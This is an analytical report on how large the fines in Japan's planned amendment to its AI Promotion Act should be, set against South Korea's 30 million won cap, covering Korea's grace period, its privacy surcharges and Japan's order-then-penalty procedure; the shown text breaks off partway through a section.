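# How large the fines in Japan's planned AI law should be, compared with South Korea's cap

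## What Japan is deciding and why South Korea's cap is the yardstick

The AI Promotion Act, formally the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of AI-related Technology, is Japan's general law on artificial intelligence. The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed it on 28 May 2025, and it came fully into force on 1 September 2025. It commits the government to spreading AI through the economy and contains no penalties. On 27 November 2026, a working group of seven experts under the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, presented the outline of a bill to amend the act. The bill would let the government issue orders to providers of advanced AI services and punish those that disobey.

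Japan has not settled how large its fines will be. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) reported a ceiling of 100 million yen (about $628,000). That is roughly thirty times the cap of 30 million won (about $21,000) in South Korea's AI Basic Act, which has been in force since January 2026. A cap here means the most that an authority or court can impose for one violation. *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*, by the news agency Jiji Press (2026), indicates that the drafters apparently had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind, and the firms affected would be large and mostly foreign. Both sums are small for companies of that size, so it is unclear whether Japan's fine would deter anyone, even though it is larger than Korea's.

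### A promotion law and its Article 16

The Japanese Cabinet Office's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（ＡＩ法）* gives two reasons for the AI Promotion Act: Japan lags in developing and using AI, and many of its citizens are uneasy about the risks. The first reason shaped most of the law's text. The law created an AI Strategy Headquarters, which includes every cabinet minister and is chaired by the prime minister, and requires the government to adopt a basic plan for AI.

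Only one of the 28 articles in Japan's existing AI law, Article 7, addresses companies in substance, according to *日本の AI 法制*, a newsletter from a network of law firms (One Asia Lawyers Group, 2026). It asks businesses that develop, supply or use AI to make an effort to use the technology actively, and says they must cooperate with national and local government measures. The second duty is worded more firmly, but neither carries a sanction.

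Article 16 is the closest the law comes to supervision. It directs the state to gather information on how people develop and use AI in Japan and abroad, and to analyse cases in which someone developed or used AI for an improper purpose, or by an improper method, and infringed the rights or interests of others. The state then uses what it learns to give companies guidance, advice and information, and to take "other necessary measures". One Asia Lawyers Group stresses that the state "shall" do this, rather than "may", so a determined government could use the article energetically.

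Compliance is voluntary for companies, however. A firm can ignore the government's requests for information and its advice without being fined. The main risk is to its reputation. One Asia Lawyers Group cites press reports that the government was considering publishing the names of businesses in some cases. A committee of the Diet's lower house attached a resolution to the bill asking officials to protect trade secrets and avoid excessive burdens when they investigate or advise.

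Japan had reasons to expect such a mild law to work, which Shuo Wang and Hiromi Yokoyama set out in a review for the journal *Risk Sciences*. KeAi Publishing summarised the review in October 2026 in *Why Japan chose to promote AI rather than regulate it*. Japanese agencies have long steered business through non-binding recommendations, a practice known as administrative guidance. Firms care about compliance and reputation, and ministries coordinate closely with organised business, so a voluntary guideline can constrain a company without legal force. Wang and Yokoyama also argue that the pressing problem for Japan was that AI was going unused. But they warn that voluntary compliance is weak protection against rare, severe events, and that writing the aim of promoting AI into statute may make regulation harder to add later.

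The supports that Wang and Yokoyama describe are mostly domestic. A developer based abroad, even one with a Japanese subsidiary, has fewer dealings with the ministries and less standing in Japanese business circles to lose, so guidance would probably bind it less.

There is limited evidence that guidance has reached a limit. In a draft framework of 18 November, the working group wrote that the state had carried out inquiries under Article 16 and that some businesses had not cooperated. *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports this and adds that the framework identifies neither the businesses nor the inquiries. We therefore don't know how many businesses were involved, whether they were foreign or Japanese, or whether they refused outright or answered in part. The statement also comes from a body that was arguing for new powers. It does establish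 that some businesses did not cooperate and faced no legal penalty, but it doesn't show how large a fine would have changed their minds.

Members of the working group had already found a second weakness, which is that Article 16 starts from an infringement of rights that has already taken place. At the first meeting, they discussed whether the state could ask for reports when harm was only a possibility, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). One view was that voluntary information-gathering works in some places but not others, and that Japan may have reached the stage where the law should require certain disclosures.

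### The review, October to December 2026

A review clause in the AI Promotion Act obliges the government to examine how the law is working as international and economic conditions change, and to act where necessary. The Diet committees that handled the bill went further in their resolutions, asking the government to consider regulatory measures, graded by risk, if new dangers appeared that existing laws and guidelines could not handle. In its second basic plan for AI, adopted in July 2026, the cabinet promised to keep the whole system, including the Act, under constant review.

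The working group sits under an expert panel on AI strategy that still works mainly on adoption. 日本時事新聞 reported in *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示 AI法改正の議論や指標づくりへ作業部会* (2026) that officials presented survey figures on generative AI at work at the panel's 26 October meeting. In information and communications, 46.8% of workers said their employer had adopted it, was testing it or let volunteers use it, compared with 8.9% in health and social care. Papers from the same meeting set out the membership and task of the working group, which would consider penalties. Its members are three professors, two lawyers, the chief executive of the AI company ABEJA and a representative of Keidanren, the main business federation. Professor Shishido of the University of Tokyo chairs it.

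The group first met on 28 October. Akihisa Shiozaki, state minister at the Cabinet Office, told the members that a simple debate over whether to tighten or loosen regulation was no longer adequate. Several members were still wary. One argument was that companies will hold back if they cannot tell whether a rule covers them, and that a law Japan cannot enforce against foreign operators will burden only domestic ones.

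On 11 November the group heard from three Japanese companies (NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions) and three foreign ones (Anthropic Japan, Google and OpenAI Japan). The Cabinet Office withheld the papers of Sakana AI and OpenAI Japan. Anthropic Japan called voluntary efforts insufficient and supported clear rules and government oversight for developers of the most advanced models. Google advised against a rigid approach and against duties that apply before a company releases a model. SB Intuitions wanted any regulatory system to work the same way wherever the provider or its servers are, because otherwise the burden would fall more heavily on firms that take precautions inside Japan. None of these positions, as 日本時事新聞 summarises them, includes an amount for a fine.

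The draft framework followed on 18 November, when the members held their third meeting by circulating papers. It endorsed penalties for firms that fail to respond to the government's demands, but did not specify the type of penalty, a cap, a technical threshold for the AI systems in scope or a date for a bill. The November outline came nine days later. Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026) carries a fuller text of the Jiji dispatch, which includes duties to prevent cyberattacks and report serious incidents, and government powers to issue recommendations and orders and to punish disobedience, but it also gives no penalty amount. Faisal reports that the government plans to submit the bill to the ordinary Diet session of 2027, which usually opens in mid-January. As of 6 December 2026, the bill was not yet before parliament.

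The evidence for the figure of 100 million yen is limited. Faisal published it on 29 November on Paktechstan, a small technology news site. The article credits the Japan Times with another detail but gives no source for the amount. The figure is plausible and is the only one available to test, but the government could still change it or could already be considering another.

### Three kinds of monetary penalty

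Japanese and Korean law distinguish three kinds of payment to the state that English-language reports tend to call "fines". They differ in who imposes them and how the amount is set.

| Kind | Who imposes it | How the amount is usually set | Japanese term | Korean term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal fine | A court, after a prosecution | Up to a maximum in the statute | *bakkin* | *beolgeum* |
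| Administrative fine | In Korea a government authority; in Japan usually a court, without a criminal trial | Up to a maximum in the statute, often a low one | *karyo* | *gwataeryo* |
| Surcharge | A regulator | By a calculation, usually from sales | *kachokin* | *gwajinggeum* |

A criminal fine requires a prosecutor to prove an offence and results in a conviction, so it is slower to impose and more serious than its amount suggests. An administrative fine penalises breaches of regulatory duties, such as failing to file a notice, and leaves no criminal record. A surcharge can increase with the size of the company's business. Japan's competition authority, for example, calculates a cartel member's surcharge from the sales that the cartel affected.

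Korea's 30 million won cap applies to an administrative fine. Japan's plan is less clear, because *bassoku*, the word for penalties in the draft framework, can cover both criminal and administrative fines. Faisal reports that individuals could face up to a year in prison. Imprisonment is a criminal punishment, so if the report is right, fines for companies are also more likely to be criminal than administrative. The thirty-to-one ratio would then compare the maximum fine for a criminal offence with the maximum for a regulatory violation, and the two laws would differ in severity by more than the ratio shows.

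### Why the comparison is with South Korea

The working group itself has looked mainly to Europe and the United States. The papers for its second meeting included a table of European and American rules, according to 日本時事新聞. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros for general-purpose AI models. Its highest cap, for prohibited practices, is 7% or 35 million euros, according to One Asia Lawyers Group. The state laws in the table, including California's, allow civil penalties of up to $1 million. A fine of 100 million yen looks modest compared with either the European or the American maximums.

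South Korea is the closer comparison because it is Japan's neighbour and also wrote its AI law chiefly to help an industry grow. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute compared the two acts and found that both establish a high-level government body for AI and treat the technology as a source of growth and national competitiveness. Japan wants to be the most AI-friendly country in the world, and South Korea wants to rank third behind the United States and China. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Stimson Center, 2026) likewise describes the Korean law as an attempt to encourage innovation while managing the risks to society. Unlike Japan's act, South Korea's sorts AI systems by risk and included fines from the start.

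That last difference makes the Korean law useful to Japan now. Legislators in Tokyo who wonder whether a promotion law can contain fines can look to Korea's, which also applies to foreign developers. Korea has given companies a one-year grace period before it imposes penalties, so Japan can learn more from the design of the fine than from its use.

Very few writers have directly compared the two countries' fines, and the relevant commentary on Korea's cap predates the 100 million yen figure. In *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, the Future of Privacy Forum called Korea's approach to enforcement "moderate" and its penalties low compared with the EU's. Its later paper, *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, compared the Japanese law with the European and Korean ones, but Japan then had no fine to compare. An alert from the law firm White & Case, *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law*,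 had already noted the absence of monetary penalties. Kyoungsic Min, a privacy lawyer writing for the professional association IAPP, argued from the draft of Korea's enforcement decree that the government had prioritised industrial promotion so heavily that the law's regulatory functions were "largely symbolic".

Ryuta Hamamoto (2026) of the company TIMEWELL wrote a guide to the Korean law for Japanese businesses in August 2026. It lists the fine of up to 30 million won for an overseas operator that fails to appoint a representative in Korea, and Hamamoto calls it dangerous that some Japanese companies had not noticed this duty. Japan had not yet proposed any fine, so the guide could not compare the two. Faisal, who knew the Japanese figure, wrote that it would give the law "teeth" and compared the plan with the rules of the EU and China, but not with Korea's.

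None of these writers measured whether companies obey the Korean law. Min judged the law as a whole, based on a draft decree. If that judgment also holds for the fine, and 30 million won deters no large developer, then a fine thirty times as large would be an improvement but may still be too small to matter to the firms Japan has in mind.

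## What South Korea's fine punishes and how the cap has worked

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Its penalty chapter has only two articles, according to the contents list published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026). Article 42 covers criminal offences and is aimed at people who leak secrets learned in official work under the Act. Article 43, the one that matters to AI companies, sets the administrative fine of up to 30 million won.

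### The three violations that carry the fine

A company risks the fine under Article 43 if it does any of the following:

- It fails to tell users in advance that a product or service runs on generative AI or on "high-impact" AI.
- It is a foreign company above a certain size and fails to appoint a domestic representative, meaning a person or firm inside Korea that deals with the regulator on its behalf.
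- It disobeys an order to stop or correct a violation. The Ministry of Science and ICT, which enforces the Act, issues these orders.

South Korea's law defines high-impact AI as systems that could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights and that operate in a listed area, such as drinking water, medical devices, hiring, loan assessments or the grading of school pupils (*Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, CSET English translation, 2025).

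The other duties in the Act carry no immediate fine. According to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a guide from a Korean law firm, a company that gives no advance notice can be fined straight away, but one that fails to label an AI-generated image first receives a corrective order.

| Duty | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|
| Tell users in advance that AI is in use | Fine of up to 30 million won |
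| Appoint a domestic representative | Fine of up to 30 million won |
| Label AI-generated output | Order, then a fine if the company disobeys |
| Check whether a system is high-impact and, if so, manage its risks, explain its results and keep it under human oversight | Order, then a fine if the company disobeys |
| Manage the safety risks of the largest AI systems | Order, then a fine if the company disobeys |
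| Assess the effect of high-impact AI on fundamental rights | None |

The last duty is the weakest because companies need only "endeavor" to carry out the assessment. A company that skips it faces neither an order nor a fine (Park, 2026, *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*).

South Korea therefore fines companies directly for failing to give required notices or to appoint a representative. For most safety duties, it fines a company only for disobeying a ministry order, not for the carelessness that led to the order. Japan's draft relies on this indirect kind of penalty.

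One practical argument for this division is that a regulator can quickly check whether a chatbot displays a notice or whether a foreign company has named a representative, but must investigate to establish whether a developer has managed the risks of a large model properly. The developer may also disagree in good faith with the ministry about what the law requires. By issuing an order, the ministry specifies what the developer must do before fining it. The drawback is that a developer that neglects serious risks cannot be fined until the ministry has investigated, issued an order and found that the developer disobeyed it. Even then, the fine is capped at 30 million won, the same as for a missing notice.

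### Large models and the limits of coverage

Article 32, on the safety of the largest systems, contains the duty that most resembles Japan's plan. It applies to a system that took at least 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train, uses state-of-the-art technology, and could have broad and significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights. The developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and submit the results to the ministry.

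When Park wrote in early 2026, no Korean model had reached that threshold. Only a few American models were thought to exceed it, and Park cites estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. In practice, the article therefore applied only to foreign developers, although its wording doesn't single them out. Park also doubts that training computation is still the right measure, since a model's abilities now depend heavily on how much computation it uses while answering. The duty would not apply to a very capable model trained below the threshold, so its developer could not face an order or fine under Article 32.

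The ministry's guidelines narrowed the Act's coverage further. Park gives the example of hiring software that one company develops, a second resells, and a third uses to assess a job applicant. Under the EU's AI Act, the developer and the hiring company both have duties to protect the applicant. On the Korean ministry's reading, the developer and the reseller must protect the hiring company, because it is the "user". The hiring company has no duties, and the main rules do not protect the applicant. A higher cap would not help the applicant, because the hiring company has committed no violation to punish. Park thinks a court could read the statute differently, as the guidelines do not bind judges.

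High-impact AI is also a small category for now. The ministry has said that few systems other than highly automated cars qualify. For most companies, only the Act's notice and labelling rules for generative AI apply, and of these, only the notice rule carries a direct fine.

### Which foreign companies need a representative

The duty to appoint a representative falls on AI companies that have no address or place of business in Korea and meet at least one of four conditions. The US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* gives the first three with dollar equivalents:

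- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won ($662 million) in the previous year;
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won ($6.6 million) in the previous year;
- an average of at least one million users a day in Korea over the last three months of the previous year.

The fourth condition is that the company has already been fined for disobeying one of the ministry's orders. Such a fine can bring even a small foreign company under the rule.

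According to Shin & Kim, the representative submits the safety results for large-scale AI, asks the ministry to confirm whether a system is high-impact, and helps the company carry out the safeguards for high-impact systems. In September 2025, when the ministry presented its plans for the enforcement decree, Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* reported that the rule would cover both companies.

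The cap is small compared with these thresholds. The maximum fine equals 0.3% of AI revenue for a company that only just meets the AI revenue threshold, and 0.003% of total revenue for one that only just meets the total revenue threshold. The share would be even smaller for the largest developers, which are far above both thresholds.

### The grace period

Companies have so far had little reason to fear even this amount. In its November 2025 release on the draft decree, the Ministry of Science and ICT promised a grace period of at least one year for administrative fines. The grace period it announced in January 2026 also covers fact-finding investigations. Shin & Kim treat corrective orders as deferred too.

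Including investigations made the grace period much broader. The ministry must investigate before it can order a company to correct a violation, and it can impose the indirect fine only if the company disobeys that order. Postponing investigations therefore also suspended orders and indirect fines for labelling, high-impact systems and large models.

The ministry can still investigate cases that raise serious social issues, such as loss of life or violations of human rights. This exception depends on harm that has already happened or is at least evident, so it does little about the rare, severe risks that Article 32 is meant to prevent. A developer could have skipped its risk assessment throughout 2026 without falling under the exception.

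The duties have applied since January 2026, and only their enforcement is on hold. The grace period could end on 22 January 2027 at the earliest, and the words "at least" allow the ministry to extend it. The ministry does not appear to have fined anyone under the Act by early December 2026. Companies' behaviour in the first year is therefore poor evidence about whether a fine of 30 million won deters violations, since they realistically faced no fine for an ordinary violation.

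*AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조벼리, 2026), an article in the Korean newspaper Electronic Times, reported that the ministry's help desk had received 461 online queries by September, 212 of them about the transparency duties. Companies were still unsure how to label AI output and how to tell whether a system was high-impact, even though detailed guidelines had been available for months. The queries suggest that at least some firms were trying to comply without the threat of a fine. But the count does not show how many queries came from large foreign developers, and a firm that had decided to ignore the law would have had no reason to ask.

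### Why legislators settled on a low cap

Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, gives the fullest account of how the Act came about. The account is detailed because Park took part in several of the events as an expert. But Park had also advised the ministry against copying the EU and has campaigned for amendments, and so judges the ministry's motives as an opponent.

The ministry's main aim, according to Park, was to pass a law quickly. A parliamentary subcommittee approved its first attempt, a combined bill, in February 2023, but civic groups and the National Human Rights Commission objected to a clause that would have allowed new AI products first and regulated them later. The bill lapsed when the parliamentary term ended in 2024. In the next term, the ministry and its allies in parliament dropped the clause and put support for industry and regulation of AI into one law. Officials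 implied informally to Park that the regulatory parts were a concession to win support from civic groups and progressive legislators.

A low fine suited that bargain. Supporters of regulation got duties and a penalty written into law, and industry got a lighter penalty than the EU's. The ministry has since presented the low fine as a strength. In its press release on the day the Act took effect, it referred to "minimum necessary regulation" and said the law kept both obligations and sanctions to a minimum.

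Legislators also knew the law was unfinished. In December 2024 the chair of the Legislation and Judiciary Committee argued that parliament should pass the bill first and fix its gaps by amendment. Park's account does not link the 30 million won figure to any estimate of harm, of what companies gain by breaking the rules, or of what would deter them. The figure seems to have resulted from a political compromise, which makes it a weak precedent for a country trying to set an effective fine.

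Foreign companies also had some influence. Park writes that the government considered the views of American technology firms carefully because of the alliance with the United States, the risk of a trade dispute and Korea's need for access to their technology. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon Web Services, sent recommendations in 2021 and again in 2025. It asked for clearer definitions, simpler reporting, no compulsory external certification and clearer limits on investigations. None of the requests that Park lists concerns the size of the fine. This may mean that the fine was already low enough, but it also fits the view that these companies worry much more about the cost of complying than about the penalties for breaking the law.

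### Industry and its critics

Korean companies have also focused on the duties. Park writes that the large domestic platforms welcome the support for industry but dislike the regulation, and that start-ups complained of an excessive burden and were often unprepared. In April 2025 the legislator Jeonga Hwang introduced a bill to delay enforcement for three years. It failed to win enough support in committee, and the National Human Rights Commission opposed postponing the regulatory provisions. The one-year grace period gave industry part of what the bill had sought.

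The Federation of Korean Industries, a business lobby, asked for 19 changes to the AI Basic Act in October 2026. *사내용 AI까지 규제?…한경협, AI기본법 19건 손질 건의* (박동해, 2026), in the newspaper Busan Ilbo, reported one complaint from business groups that AI a company uses only internally falls under the same rules as AI for outside customers. The complaint is not entirely accurate for the notice and labelling duties, because Shin & Kim list an exemption from them for AI that a provider uses solely for its own internal business.

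A small fine can still be a burden for small companies. The maximum fine would equal 3% of annual revenue for a start-up with revenue of 1 billion won, but 0.003% for a company with revenue of 1 trillion won. Complaints from Korean start-ups are therefore compatible with the criticism that the fine is too weak for OpenAI or Google.

That criticism comes from several sources. Min, the privacy lawyer, had dismissed the law's regulatory side as largely symbolic before it took effect. Civic groups led by the lawyers' association Minbyun wanted bans on certain uses of AI, as in the EU, but the Act contains none. When it took effect, they issued a statement accusing it of neglecting citizens' safety and human rights. They object partly to weak sanctions in general, but raising the 30 million won cap would not fully address their objection, because it would not add a ban or extend protection to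 the job applicant in Park's example.

### The 2026 amendment bills

Legislators began trying to change the Act within months. In *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, 안 (2026) counted nine amendment bills introduced between 22 June and 3 August. Two were open for public notice at the time, and seven were with parliament's science and ICT committee.

Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party and nine colleagues proposed the bill closest to Japan's concerns on 3 August. It would let the state designate and manage high-risk AI models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. Its sponsors argue that the Act has only general rules on high-impact AI and no adequate system for dangerous models or the cyber threats they create. Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party and eleven others had proposed rules for AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Companies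 would have to set the limits of an agent's authority in advance and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems.

Other bills would extend or relax existing duties:

- A Progressive Party proposal would count AI that assigns work or manages staff as high-impact.
- A Democratic Party bill would remove the labelling duty where AI has only helped with simple editing, such as colour correction.
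- Ahn Cheol-soo's bill would have developers add machine-readable labels and service providers add labels that people can see.

안 describes eight of the nine bills and mentions no change to the fine in any of them. If parliament created a new duty for high-risk models but left the penalty article unchanged, the maximum fine for a developer that defied an order about that duty would still be 30 million won. The Korean debate in 2026 has focused much more on companies' duties than on the penalties for breaching them.

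The government's own programme has the same emphasis. The Presidential Council on National AI Strategy told the ministry to amend the Act to protect people affected by AI instead of its users. It also asked for clearer division of duties among developers, distributors and businesses that use AI, and for better transparency rules. The ministry has set up a task force to prepare the amendment. Park's list of the council's instructions includes nothing on penalties.

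The amendments passed so far do more to support AI than to control it. Amendments that took effect on 21 July 2026 direct public bodies to give AI products priority consideration and provide help for people who have difficulty using AI (Edaily, *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는*, 2026). Another, passed in October, requires training data built with government money to go into a shared national hub (이경태, *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화*, 2026). In November the council's vice-chair, Ha Jung-woo, promised to align all ministries' AI legislation around the AI Basic Act (조벼리, *하정우 부위원장 “AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화”*, 2026). That could make the Act more important without increasing its fine.

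### Korea's much larger privacy penalties

South Korea can punish technology companies more heavily under its privacy law than under its AI law, which has a low cap on fines. Under the Personal Information Protection Act, the regulator can impose a surcharge based on a company's revenue. Until September 2023, the ceiling was 3% of the revenue connected with the violation. An amendment then based the ceiling on total revenue, excluding any part the company can show is unrelated.

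In September 2022 the Personal Information Protection Commission ordered Google to pay 69.2 billion won and Meta to pay 30.8 billion won after finding that they had used people's personal information for targeted advertising without valid consent. The penalties totalled about 100 billion won (Chung, Han and colleagues, *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, 2025). Both companies sued, and the Seoul Administrative Court ruled against them in January 2025. In August 2025 the commission imposed a larger surcharge, about 134.8 billion won, on SK Telecom, Korea's largest mobile operator, after hackers obtained the data of some 23 million subscribers.

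By contrast, in July 2023 the same commission fined OpenAI 3.6 million won, about $2,800 at the time, for not promptly reporting a leak of personal data that affected 687 users in Korea.

| Company and year | Kind of penalty | Amount (won) | Compared with the AI Basic Act's cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022 | Surcharge | 69.2 billion | About 2,300 times |
| Meta, 2022 | Surcharge | 30.8 billion | About 1,000 times |
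| OpenAI, 2023 | Administrative fine | 3.6 million | About one eighth |
| SK Telecom, 2025 | Surcharge | 134.8 billion | About 4,500 times |

OpenAI's fine was so small mainly because the privacy law treats late reporting as a procedural failure, punishable by an administrative fine and not a surcharge. The commission imposed both on SK Telecom, a surcharge for poor security and an administrative fine of 9.6 million won for late notification. Administrative fines are small elsewhere in Korean law, too. Chung and colleagues describe a 2023 case in which the communications regulator fined five providers of child-monitoring apps a total of 16.5 million won for failing to obtain proper consent.

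By these standards, 30 million won is not an unusually low cap for failing to display a notice or appoint a representative. It looks much more unusual for a developer that defies an order about the safety of a powerful model, which is a serious substantive violation that the AI Basic Act punishes as a procedural one. Legislators chose this low cap even though they could have used a revenue-based surcharge like the one in a related Korean law.

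South Korea has been moving towards heavier penalties outside AI law. *개보위, 개인정보 보호체계 '예방 중심' 전환* (2026), an article on the news site iNews24, reported in July that the privacy commission would impose surcharges of up to 10% of revenue for serious or repeated violations. It would reduce the surcharge for companies that invest in security beyond their legal duties or that detect and report incidents quickly. The communications regulator has also sought to double the maximum penalty for forcing app developers to use a store's own payment system, from 3% to 6% of the relevant revenue. The legal publisher Chambers describes this change as aimed particularly at companies like Google and Apple.

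An AI developer that mishandles personal data in Korea can also face these privacy penalties. For a company with annual revenue of 1 trillion won, the threshold for the representative rule, a 3% surcharge would be 30 billion won. That is a thousand times the maximum fine for defying an order under the AI Basic Act.

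## Deciding what conduct Japan's fine should punish

A fine of 100 million yen can be severe or trivial, depending on what a company has to do to incur it. If the government orders a developer to add a filter that costs 20 million yen, a fine five times as large gives the developer a good reason to obey. But if the order is to withdraw a model that earns billions of yen a year in Japan, paying the fine is far cheaper than obeying. The amount also has little effect on how careful a company is beforehand if the company can escape the fine by correcting its behaviour after the government catches it.

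The working group has made more progress on what triggers the fine than on its amount. Within a month, it moved from a list of options that included punishing careless providers outright to a plan to punish only companies that defy the state.

### Which providers the duties would cover

On 11 November, Cabinet Office officials showed the group a grid that sorted AI systems by whether they exceeded a certain level of performance, and risks by whether they were "specific". The officials saw a strong need for binding law only for the specific risks of high-performance AI. Existing laws and guidelines would cover the rest, 日本時事新聞 reported.

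The draft framework of 18 November described those risks as someone misusing AI for a cyberattack or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, or AI behaving unexpectedly and causing serious disruption. The group thought it inappropriate to cover every risk of AI in one law. A company whose hiring software discriminates against applicants would therefore probably face no fine under the amended AI Promotion Act, however many people the software harmed.

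A provider would have duties only if its AI is powerful enough and people in Japan use it enough. The group wants to cover AI that could play a central part in causing serious harm, and it may exempt services that carry little risk by design, such as those built for a single purpose. It has not chosen a performance threshold. According to the papers for its first meeting, the EU presumes a "systemic risk" in general-purpose models trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations, while California and other American states use 10<sup>26</sup>. One member replied that capable models will need less computation in future, so the law should also measure what models can do. Measuring capability would follow the danger more closely, but developers can't predict how a model will score in a government test as reliably as they can count its training computation in advance.

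The test of use in Japan is meant to ensure that a business can recognise when it has a legal duty, which the group considered necessary. A company with many Japanese users would almost certainly know that it has them. Foreign services would fall under the law on the same terms. According to Faisal, the government would designate "specified service providers" by performance and number of users, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese developer DeepSeek would all qualify if people in Japan use their services enough. Formal designation would remove most arguments about whether a company knew of its duties.

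However, the number of users is a poor measure of danger, because a single criminal can launch an attack with a model that hardly anyone else in Japan uses. The test would better indicate how much business a provider has to lose in Japan, which matters for enforcement but has little to do with the risks the group wants to reduce.

The law would not cover most other companies, so the possible fines would fall on a small number of model providers. The group expects the original provider to make a model safe, and it advised caution about placing the same duties on businesses that only build that model into their own products. People and companies that only use AI would not face penalties, according to a report by the news agency Kyodo, relayed by the Chinese technology site IT Home (2026) in *日本拟修改人工智能法*.

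Members also pointed out that the developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, may be unknown. A penalty for disobeying an order cannot work if the government has nobody to send the order to.

Another gap concerns work done before a company offers a service. A member pointed out on 28 October that Japan's sector-specific laws apply close to the point of use, so no rules govern the development and testing of models. But the framework places its duties on "AI service providers", meaning those who offer information-processing services that use AI. A laboratory that experiments with a dangerous model internally and does not offer it to anyone in Japan would seem to have no duties under the plan.

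### What a covered provider would have to do

A covered provider's main duty would be to take measures that keep its AI safe. Kyodo's examples include making a model refuse to explain how to carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and preventing it from straying into other companies' servers. Faisal adds that providers of AI with offensive cybersecurity abilities would have to verify their users and refuse requests that amount to cyberattacks.

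These examples leave the standard of care open. Users keep finding ways around safeguards, so no provider can promise that its model will never give a harmful answer. The bill could require reasonable efforts, a minimum score in a government test or a fixed procedure such as testing before release. The choice matters a great deal if the state punishes neglect directly, because a court would then have to decide how many failures amount to a crime, but less if officials can first tell the provider what to fix.

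Providers would also have to report to the government. The officials' draft of 11 November had one item on reporting. A week later the group had split it into a duty to report serious harm when it occurs and a power for the state to demand reports. The framework calls it "indispensable" that the government can gather information quickly when serious harm has occurred or may occur. Covering harm that has not yet happened would fix the weakness members had found in Article 16.

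It is unclear whether a company could be punished for concealing an incident. 日本時事新聞's account of the framework reproduces a table listing penalties for breaching "the reporting duty" or an order. The framework's text instead describes penalties for companies that do not comply with a request for a report or a recommendation to take measures. If the bill follows the table, a provider that hides a serious incident could be punished even if no official has asked about it. Under the text's version, the provider would face no penalty for its silence until the government learned of the incident some other way and demanded a report. The Jiji dispatch on the November outline, *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*, mentions punishment only for disobeying orders.

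The Diet may find this point more important than the size of the fine, because officials cannot recommend or order anything about a problem they do not know about.

### From inspection to penalty

Together, the accounts of the November outline describe the following procedure:

1. The government learns of a possible problem, for example from an incident report or from an assessment by the AI Safety Institute, the state body that evaluates AI models.
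2. If the safeguards look inadequate, officials may inspect the provider's premises.
3. The government recommends specific improvements.
4. If the provider ignores the recommendation, the government orders it to make them.
5. If the provider disobeys the order, it faces a penalty.

Jiji and Kyodo both report recommendations, orders and penalties for disobedience. Only Faisal reports the inspections. Faisal also reports the penalty for false reports and the plan to name companies publicly. Neither news agency gives the amount of the fine or the length of the prison term, so the evidence is much stronger for the procedure than for the size of the penalties.

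| What the company does | Planned consequence | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Takes inadequate safety measures | A recommendation, perhaps after an inspection; no immediate penalty | Kyodo; only Faisal for the inspection |
| Ignores a recommendation | An order, and possibly public naming | Kyodo; only Faisal for the naming |
| Disobeys an order | A fine of up to 100 million yen for the company, and apparently up to a year in prison for individuals | Jiji and Kyodo for a penalty; only Faisal for the fine and prison term |
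| Refuses a demand for a report | A penalty of unknown size | The 18 November framework |
| Files a false report | A penalty of unknown size | Only Faisal |
| Conceals a serious incident | Unclear | The framework's table and text differ |

The prison term should be interpreted with caution. Faisal writes that "individuals found in violation" could face up to a year in prison straight after describing the fine for companies that disobey orders, so the natural reading is that both punish the same breach. Many Japanese regulatory laws punish the manager or employee who committed the offence and also fine the company. Japan's privacy law is also a precedent for combining a maximum of one year in prison with a 100 million yen fine for the company.

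The framework's text also differs from the later accounts on recommendations. Read literally, it would let the state punish a company for ignoring one, whereas in all three accounts of the November outline an order comes before any fine. The later version makes more sense, since a recommendation that carries a criminal penalty would in effect be an order. Naming a company that ignored a recommendation would still put some pressure on it before any order, depending on how much it cares about its reputation.

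The law would need a separate penalty for refusing an inspection. Japanese laws that allow inspections commonly make it an offence to refuse or obstruct one, but no account of the November outline mentions such an offence. Without that penalty, a provider could keep officials out and wait for an order, which the officials would have to write with less information.

### Why the working group rejected direct penalties

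The group began with harsher options. According to the minutes of the 28 October meeting, which do not name the speakers, members suggested considering emergency orders and direct penalties for cases involving public safety. A direct penalty would let a court punish a provider for the neglect itself. An emergency order would let the government skip the recommendation and order a provider to act at once, for example by shutting off a function that criminals were using in an attack.

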